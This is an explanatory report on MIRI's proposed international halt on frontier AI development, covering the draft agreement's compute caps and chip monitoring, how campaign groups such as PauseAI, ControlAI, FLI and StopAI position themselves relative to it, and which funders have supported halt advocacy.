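# How AI safety organizations responded to MIRI's call for an international halt

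## What did MIRI ask for, and what counts as agreeing with it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2000, that campaigns for governments to stop the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. For most of its history it did technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI describes itself as the first organization to work on alignment as a technical problem for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that Nate Soares, who led the institute in 2020, had judged a research push begun in 2017 to have "largely failed". The update put policy and communications ahead of research. Campaign groups, funders, AI companies, researchers and think tanks that also worry about AI have since taken positions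 on MIRI's demand or avoided doing so.

MIRI wants a halt because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, summarizes the argument. Engineers create a modern AI system by running a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from those weights why the system made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can install a chosen goal by adjusting them. If a system more capable than people had goals that did not include human survival, it could disempower humanity on purpose or as a side effect. The hardest alignment problems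 would probably appear only once people could no longer recover from a failure.

MIRI does not want humanity to give up on superintelligence for good. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that aligned AI could make the future radically more prosperous (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Supporting the halt also doesn't require MIRI's near-certainty of doom. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would justify a halt, and that governments worried mainly about mass unemployment, misuse or geopolitical instability might want one too. Whether an organization shares MIRI's forecast therefore doesn't determine whether it supports the policy.

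### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs in a TIME magazine article published under his name alone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the article as the start of a new wave of public outreach, and reports that it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

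MIRI adopted the demand in its own name in 2024. Its communications strategy that year gave its objective as convincing major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, worldwide. MIRI feared that ordinary legislative bargaining would reduce weaker bills to useless compromises, and said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can propose without ridicule. It also made what it called a less dramatic request, for an "off-switch". Governments and AI companies would prepare the international controls on computing power and the working procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decided to.

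A year later, in May 2025, MIRI introduced a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and said its favored scenario was to build an off-switch first and coordinate an international halt at some later point. The agenda compared that route with other futures, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects, and concluded that every alternative carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) describes one way the switch might come to be used, in which an AI disaster persuades the United States or the wider world that worse is imminent, governments agree on a short pause, and a domestic pause then serves as leverage for a global one.

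Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and a draft treaty went online with it. The draft would have created a strongly centralized international authority with its own verification staff. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a version that moved most of the verification to the leading states and their existing intelligence services, and used the word "agreement" instead of "treaty".

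MIRI also began asking more of the public over the same period. In autumn 2025, it mostly asked readers of its *Take Action* page to spread awareness, for example by talking to co-workers. On its 2026 action page, MIRI asks readers to press their representatives for an "urgent, international pause on frontier AI development" and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledge. In 2024, MIRI had said it was not investing in protests.

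MIRI has used several words for the same aim, including shutdown, halt, moratorium and pause. On its page about itself, it has even written of stopping AI development "altogether" until someone solves alignment. "Pause" is the word most likely to mislead, because someone who tells a pollster or a petition that they favor one may have six months in mind. MIRI's action page gives no length for the pause, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades.

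### What the November 2025 agreement would do

The agreement is the most exact statement of what MIRI wants, so it is the best standard for judging whether another organization agrees. It starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of the coalition's governing Executive Council. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions if that failed.

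The proposal's central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the proposal's figures, two openly available models from 2025 already exceed the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The proposal sets the cap low on the grounds that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and that setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

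States would have to know where AI chips are to enforce the cap. Coalition members would gather the chips into declared data centers, where inspectors with physical access would check whether the machines were running existing models or training new ones. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few firms can make them.

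A cap on computing power would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ in a little under six years. So the coalition would also restrict research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. This restriction goes further beyond regulating companies than any other part of the agreement, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the restricted research, few enough, they think, for states to check compliance through interviews and whistleblower programs.

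The coalition would respond to open violations with export controls and sanctions first, and could escalate to disrupting a project that was heading for superintelligence. The authors leave the conditions for ending the halt open to negotiation. They suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, a consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They also concede drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its enforcement powers.

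Scher and colleagues say the political will for these measures does not yet exist, and they judge that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough. They propose a staged approach that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds obligations as concern grows. This makes an organization's support for an early stage hard to interpret, because a think tank may favor chip tracking or US–Chinese talks for its own reasons and want nothing further.

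### How strict is a limit of 16 chips?

An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in AI training, and a well-run cluster might achieve half of that in practice. Sixteen chips then deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Dividing the cap of 10²⁴ by that rate gives 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs in late 2025, would take about 2,000 years. Developers can also train with less precise numbers, at which an H100 manages about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The times then halve, to about two years and 1,000 years. (The chips would also run out of memory for a frontier model long before they ran out of centuries.)

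The same cluster would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, or one week at the lower precision. The chip limit alone therefore would not enforce the requirement to seek approval for medium-sized runs, so the coalition would also need its inspectors and informants.

The limit looks less arbitrary when you consider how someone might cheat. Finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days takes only about 230 H100s at the higher precision, which would cost some $7 million at the paper's prices. Many companies could afford that, and 230 chips are much easier to hide than the 100,000 or more needed to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. If sizeable clusters could go unmonitored, anyone patient could complete a forbidden run, which is why a cap this low comes with such an intrusive search for hardware.

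### Five positions that resemble one another

Proposals to slow AI development differ in what would trigger them, what they would stop and what would end them, though people in public debate often call them all a "pause".

| Position | What triggers it | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | A decision by states; no further danger sign needed | Frontier training, and research toward more capable general AI, in every country | States judge that development can proceed safely, possibly after decades |
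| Prohibition on superintelligence | A law or treaty; no further danger sign needed | The building of superintelligence; other AI development stays lawful | In the best-known version, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Conditional pause | A danger sign named in advance appears and the matching safeguards are missing | The training or release that the commitment covers | The safeguards are ready |
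| Pacing | Developers or governments judge that safety work or society is falling behind | Nothing outright; frontier development slows down | No fixed point; the speed stays open to adjustment |
| Controlled takeoff | States agree to monitor AI chips together | Unmonitored and racing development; supervised frontier work goes on slowly | Supervised AI systems help produce enough safety research to justify going further |

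A halt is hardest to distinguish from a prohibition on superintelligence, because MIRI itself links the two. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as what such a prohibition could look like in practice. They argue that an effective ban has to begin well below superintelligence, because nobody can say which training run will produce a dangerous system.

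Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes a narrower measure. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece for the British broadcaster LBC, he says that his group's draft bill would outlaw superintelligence but let other AI development for defense and competitiveness continue. A company that trained an ordinary chatbot with 10²⁵ FLOP would break MIRI's agreement but might well comply with a ban like Miotti's. Signing the 2025 statement is therefore evidence of support for a prohibition, but it does not show whether the signatory accepts MIRI's view of what enforcing one requires.

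Supporters of a conditional pause want to wait for evidence. Scher and colleagues give MIRI's reply, which is that the field can't reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear and that waiting makes a halt harder to carry out. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and while they wait, more chips spread to more places. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. MIRI's own scenario for the off-switch includes a disaster followed by a short pause, but that pause leads to the halt, whereas under a conditional commitment work resumes as soon as the safeguards exist.

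In 2026, AI companies and their staff use the term "pacing". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called on companies to "pace the frontier" together, and has said that the US government would need to grant them a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss it. Employees of several companies made a related appeal in a July 2026 letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes wanting the ability to slow down from wanting to slow down now. The ability comes close to MIRI's lesser request, the off-switch. Someone can fully support having it and still hope that nobody ever uses it, which is far from MIRI's objective.

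Of the alternatives to MIRI's agreement, a controlled takeoff shares the most mechanisms with it. Both require states to locate the chips and monitor what runs on them. But under a controlled takeoff, states would use that control to let capabilities grow slowly, and would use supervised AI systems for safety research. Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research this way might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Since they also list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, much of the dispute is about when supervised development should begin.

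### Reading a response

A direct reply to MIRI names the institute, its book or its agreement and answers it. A general position concerns pausing or slowing AI and may have been written without MIRI in mind. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quoted that sentence and told readers that now was an excellent time to ask their representatives for an international halt. Anthropic's sentence is still a general position, and it supports having the option of a temporary measure.

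MIRI describes the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI and others as organizations "doing similar work", but this doesn't show whether they want a halt. Similarly, Scher and colleagues thank several outside researchers for comments on their draft, but add that those researchers do not necessarily endorse it.

It also matters whether a statement represents an organization or only the people who signed it. MIRI makes this distinction in its own publications. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a recent post by Aaron Scher on behalf of the institute, while essays in MIRI's Single Author Series are not presented as the views of the whole institute. Employees of AI companies seldom have such a label for their statements. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 546 people at Anthropic had signed the July letter by the evening of July 28. That was 9.8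 percent of the staff, based on LinkedIn's headcount, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Senior employees were overrepresented among the signers. These are large numbers for an open letter about the signers' own employers' products, but the letter represents only the views of those who signed. The employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

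An organization's silence is also ambiguous. A funder that has never mentioned the agreement may oppose it, think it premature, or consider public comment outside its role. MIRI has claimed that many people at more cautious organizations privately agree with it, but views that people will not state publicly cannot count as their organization's support.

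## Which campaign groups support a halt, and how do their demands differ from MIRI's?

Five campaign groups want governments to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence: PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and StopAI. PauseAI and PauseAI US ask for something close to MIRI's halt. ControlAI and FLI have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and StopAI wants a permanent ban. PauseAI has promoted MIRI's book, but each group campaigns on its own text rather than MIRI's November 2025 agreement.

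### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the group took its name from an open letter that FLI, now its largest single funder, had published two months earlier.

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This covers models that have over 10¹² parameters, take over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Every UN member state would sign a treaty, and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve deployments and larger training runs. PauseAI added that alignment may prove unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems.

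PauseAI's compute limit is ten times MIRI's. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the two 2025 models that exceed MIRI's limit, would fall below PauseAI's. They would probably still fail PauseAI's capability test, since both outperform GPT-4. That test catches efficient models that a compute limit misses, but it is harder to enforce because inspectors can count chips before a training run begins but can only guess what the finished model will be able to do.

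For small models, PauseAI may be the stricter of the two. It gives one billion parameters as an example of the size at which a developer should need approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model of that size trained on 20 billion tokens would need

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about one-eightieth of the 10²² at which MIRI's approval requirement begins. (Developers often train small models on far more text than this, which would narrow the gap or close it.)

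The proposals also differ on research. PauseAI says governments should consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and holding back improvements in chips, while MIRI would restrict the research itself. Tiered compute limits predate the current versions of both proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included a "Moratorium Threshold", which no state could allow a developer to cross, and a separate "Danger Threshold" that would trigger regulation.

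PauseAI has changed its mind about countries acting alone. In 2024, it said that individual countries could and should pause right away, and named California in particular, though it did not expect anyone to keep pausing for long without the others. In mid-2026, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the demand is for a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They also called the pause an instrument that PauseAI would give up if a better way of preventing catastrophe appeared. MIRI is less flexible. In 2025, it compared the alternatives to a halt and rejected all of them.

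At protests, PauseAI sometimes asks for less than a treaty. In its invitation to a march with the group Pull the Plug, it asked the heads of the three leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause if everyone else paused too and independent auditors verified it. It said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done so. An executive could make that statement and keep training models indefinitely, because the conditions might never be met.

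PauseAI organizes protests, lobbies politicians and trains volunteers to do both. Da Rui and Fournes report that it has organized in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023. They count 300 participants at a London march in February 2026, which they call the largest AI safety protest to date. They argue that this work is needed because many politicians already believe the warnings but hear nothing about them from voters. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's Brussels conference that she agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Her response fits their argument, but one supportive legislator is thin evidence that public pressure is what's missing.

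PauseAI's most explicit support for MIRI came in autumn 2025, when it arranged eight events in four countries for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its announcement, PauseAI invited people to learn about the book's warning and "begin to use their voice" for a treaty pausing frontier AI. It wrote in its newsletter that the book could "ignite public awareness" of the extinction threat. These statements endorse the book and a treaty in general, but they do not commit PauseAI to MIRI's cap or its limits on research.

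PauseAI US is a separate organization, which PauseAI's legal information lists as a California nonprofit registered in January 2024, with Holly Elmore as its contact. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* profile, she says the group wants an international treaty to stop frontier work until there is "representative oversight" and developers can continue safely. Representative oversight is a political condition, so a technical breakthrough in alignment would not end the pause on its own. PauseAI US has also sought federal and state safeguards, while MIRI was warier of such partial measures in 2024. It works through local volunteer groups, petitions and meetings with members of Congress. In a reply to da Rui and Fournes's post, its development director said it had three staff.

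### What did the signers of the October 2025 statement agree to?

FLI's one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: broad agreement among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

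The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence drew signatures from people of different professions and political camps. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security advisor under Barack Obama. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) adds Prince Harry and Meghan, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) adds the rapper will.i.am. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures when he wrote. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates. At MIRI, Soares supported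 the statement but said he would have written a different one.

| Point | FLI's statement | MIRI's November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Effect on models of 2025's scale | None stated | Nobody could train another DeepSeek-R1 |
| Who enforces it | Not stated | A coalition led by the United States and China |
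| Chips | Not mentioned | In declared data centers; no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together elsewhere |
| Research | Not mentioned | Restrictions on work that advances general AI or undermines verification |
| Violations | Not mentioned | Export controls and sanctions, then possibly disruption of the project |
| What ends it | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Conditions that states negotiate |

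Signers of FLI's statement endorsed a prohibition and two conditions for lifting it. The statement does not commit them to a treaty, or even to government action in more than one country. It gives the public a say in whether the prohibition is lifted, which MIRI's agreement does not guarantee because it leaves the terms for resuming development to states.

The statement's most important omission is a start date. Mowshowitz, who signed it, took it to cover only projects that might plausibly produce superintelligence. He argued that if superintelligence is years away, as the statement's loudest critics think, no reasonable version would slow development much in the meantime. By contrast, Abecassis, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, writes of "an immediate and decisive halt" to pushing the frontier of general AI.

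Other readers disagreed about what the sentence asks for. Russell said the group was not seeking "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but proposing a requirement for adequate safety measures, The Decoder reported. Semafor described it as a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, wrote that the signers were demanding a pause in work until it was safe. The sentence's vagueness helps explain how Bannon and Rice could both sign.

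Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected to the statement's vagueness. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone would take a global body with enormous power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can establish a shared goal before drafting plans. Max Tegmark of FLI pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Those replies justify signing a vague statement, but they leave open how burdensome enforcement would be. MIRI had already drafted an answer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk given two months earlier, had proposed an international monitoring body, a ban on large-scale training and restrictions on research. The November version partly supports Ball's view, since it acknowledges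 that its inspections and research limits are unpleasant. It also answers part of his objection by leaving most verification to the leading states rather than to a single global authority.

FLI has asked for different things at different times. Its 2023 letter sought a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky called the pause better than no moratorium but declined to sign, because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". In September 2026, *Statement*, by FLI's president (Aguirre, 2026), called on every country to require licenses under which companies must guarantee safety before development and again before release, and to make companies liable and executives criminally liable. It also called on countries to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all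 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

A country could start on all of these without waiting for a treaty. Under such a license, a company that could give the required guarantee might be allowed to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's agreement would forbid that training regardless of the guarantee. FLI's September position is therefore closer to strict regulation with one outright prohibition than to an international halt.

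### ControlAI and the bills to ban superintelligence

ControlAI lobbies legislators directly with briefings and draft bills. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence at home and prevent it abroad. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, made the fullest case for this in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion. He argues that an international ban is enforceable because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, another, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and satellites can detect the data centers. Countries in the agreement would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

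Much of this resembles MIRI's plan, including the worry that better algorithms and smaller hardware will eventually make monitoring impossible. MIRI would restrict research for that reason, whereas Miotti's essay cites it as a reason to act soon. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead the coalition, which Abecassis compares to past defensive pacts between rivals. Writing for LBC in September, Miotti instead wanted the US and its allies to lead, seeking bilateral agreements backed by "credible deterrence" and by the West's control of the chip supply. He rejected a global regulator.

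Miotti would ban superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. This definition is difficult to apply because a company accused of building such a system could answer that its own is controllable, and neither side could settle the matter before the system existed. MIRI's compute cap avoids that argument but would also forbid many harmless models. Miotti gives no date or test for ending the ban in either article. He says only that no technical solution is in sight, and Hunt, who supports ControlAI's campaign, speaks of a prohibition "for the foreseeable future".

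Miotti also rejects pacing, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September 2026. Slowing the path to superintelligence, he writes, "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He gives two reasons in his June essay. Research on controlling AI lags far behind capabilities, so a delayed superintelligence could still be uncontrollable. And even if one team learned to control such a system, nothing would stop another company or country from building an uncontrolled one. The first reason is questionable, since a slower pace might let safety research catch up. The second is stronger because it applies even if that research succeeds, but it is a better argument against voluntary pacing by a few companies than against a slowdown that governments enforce on everyone. Aguirre, by contrast, welcomed the calls for pacing but said they were not enough.

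In June, Miotti counted more than 150 legislators in the UK and Canada who supported ControlAI, warned of an extinction-level threat and wanted binding limits, "up to a ban". Some may therefore want limits well short of a ban.

Two bills followed in September. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the first on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with Representative Greg Casar as his partner in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a separate pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress could reach that administrative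 milestone in a year or two even if alignment were no closer to being solved, and frontier training could then resume under the regulator's rules.

The ban's definition is broader than its title suggests. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that developers could easily modify to do so. It separately covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. FLI's statement concerns AI that far outperforms everyone at nearly everything. An opponent of the AI companies could argue that models already on the market meet the first part of the Sanders–Casar definition. If a court agreed, the ban would come closer to MIRI's halt than either sponsor's summary states.

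On September 8, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill with cross-party support that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to promote an international agreement to ban it. Miotti calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. Later that month, he reported that more than 70 parliamentarians had called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, which was then before Parliament without the government's backing. ControlAI had also spent several months showing its own draft bill for the United States to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti lists the Sanders–Casar bill among the signs of political momentum but does not claim that ControlAI wrote it.

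### Who does which job?

Da Rui and Fournes describe the movement using the activist Bill Moyer's view that successful movements need four kinds of participant. Citizens make concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, change agents organize the public, and rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes count MIRI and ControlAI as reformers and PauseAI as a change agent, and explain that PauseAI runs protests to show politicians how many voters care.

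MIRI no longer fits the scheme so neatly. In 2024 it declined to invest in protests, but it now collects pledges for a march in Washington that needs 100,000 people, more than 300 times the turnout that PauseAI reported for its London march. MIRI has thus taken on some organizing work but has not yet had to show that it can draw a crowd. It also directs its readers to PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* in turn recommends an article by Miotti, an interview with Yudkowsky and a video about FLI's statement.

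All of these groups depend on being able to distance themselves from people who frighten the public. That has been hardest with StopAI.

### StopAI and the break over lawbreaking

StopAI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, to prevent human extinction, mass unemployment and other harms. The ban would stay in place whatever alignment researchers discovered. MIRI, by contrast, still hopes that humanity will one day build superintelligence safely. StopAI describes its method as non-violent civil resistance, and its members have broken the law to protest at OpenAI.

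Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that the two had wanted illegal civil disobedience. Reichstadter later held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2025, the authorities booked him into jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

That November, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at its offices. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, StopAI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026,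 and StopAI said it had removed both founders in 2025.

Goldman was responding to a recent attempt to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The accused man had posted in the public online forums of both PauseAI and StopAI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI found 34 messages from him on its server, none containing an explicit call for violence. StopAI said he stopped posting on its forum after learning that talk of violence would get him banned. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks morally wrong and contrary to the group's aims. PauseAI now has a rule to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence.

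### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

The two pause groups disagree about how to treat people who work at AI companies. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work there and wrong to be friendly toward those who do. Dave Kasten, another AI safety advocate, complained in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post that she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. He said she had also attacked Mowshowitz and Anthropic's Amanda Askell, and that Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had publicly opposed her attacks on Askell. Two of Elmore's colleagues defended her, arguing that if someone thinks their employer may well destroy humanity, working there is a moral choice and others may say so.

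Elmore takes the same hard line toward the wider community in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, her fundraising appeal for PauseAI US. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) She writes that trying to convince effective altruists is no longer worth her time. She predicts that the movement will split into camps for and against the AI industry, and that meaningful technical safety work will come only after a pause. Da Rui and Fournes, however, wrote their post to win over the AI safety community.

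Later in 2026, PauseAI announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". Commenters under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote PauseAI's reasoning that pointing out harmful actions is fine, but attacking people's character violates its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters wanted the split but objected to this argument, saying that people decide whom to trust by judging character from conduct, and that nobody should call this violence. Others pointed to a blog post in which Elmore had compared AI developers' position to that of the Nuremberg defendants, and disagreed about whether calling for such trials amounts to calling for violence or for ordinary justice. One of Elmore's defenders said that her harshness makes it easier for others to criticize the companies more openly.

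Yudkowsky appears to have sided with PauseAI. A commenter whom another participant addressed as Eliezer wrote that, in PauseAI's position, he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organization's name to do it, though he said he was not endorsing all of PauseAI's reasons. The name matters because the two groups still ask for nearly the same treaty, and a member of Congress who hears from one may not know the other exists.

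## Which funders pay for halt advocacy, and which do not?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and, since early 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have given money to organizations that campaign for a halt. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has made no known grant for that purpose. This matters because Coefficient advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

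### Who paid for MIRI?

Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for years, but as a research institute. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported doubts about the value of MIRI's approach compared with other AI safety research, and difficulty judging the work's technical quality. It still increased its support, with $3.75 million over three years.

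According to Good Ventures, the 2019 grant was for alignment research, a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee, and added money that November. It used the same committee for its largest grant to MIRI, in February 2020. Open Philanthropy lists that grant as $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists it as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million may have come from another donor advised by Open Philanthropy.

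| Date | Donor or adviser | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 over three years |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors to MIRI's fundraiser | $1,802,437 |
| December 2025 | SFF, matching those donations | $1,600,000 |
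| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 |

The four Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI total about $14.6 million. They show that Open Philanthropy was once willing to fund MIRI despite doubting its methods, but not that it supported a halt, which MIRI first demanded in its own name in 2024. The last known grant was in 2020. MIRI then relied on donations from 2020 and 2021 and ran no fundraiser for six years, so the lack of later grants may be due as much to MIRI not asking as to Open Philanthropy refusing.

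In December 2025, MIRI held a fundraiser that tested whether donors would pay for its new work. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. It wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, so it set a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) agreed to match the first $1.6 million. SFF distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in 2025 it recommended about $34 million in grants to 89 organizations, most of it for work on AI.

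MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, 57 percent of its target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of the donors were new and gave 38 percent of the money. MIRI had not known how many of its past supporters would pay for advocacy, and 155 did. Most of the money arrived in the last week of December, which is normal for American charities.

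Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million in a few months, more than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined. Moskovitz's gift alone exceeded MIRI's expected 2026 budget of about $8 million.

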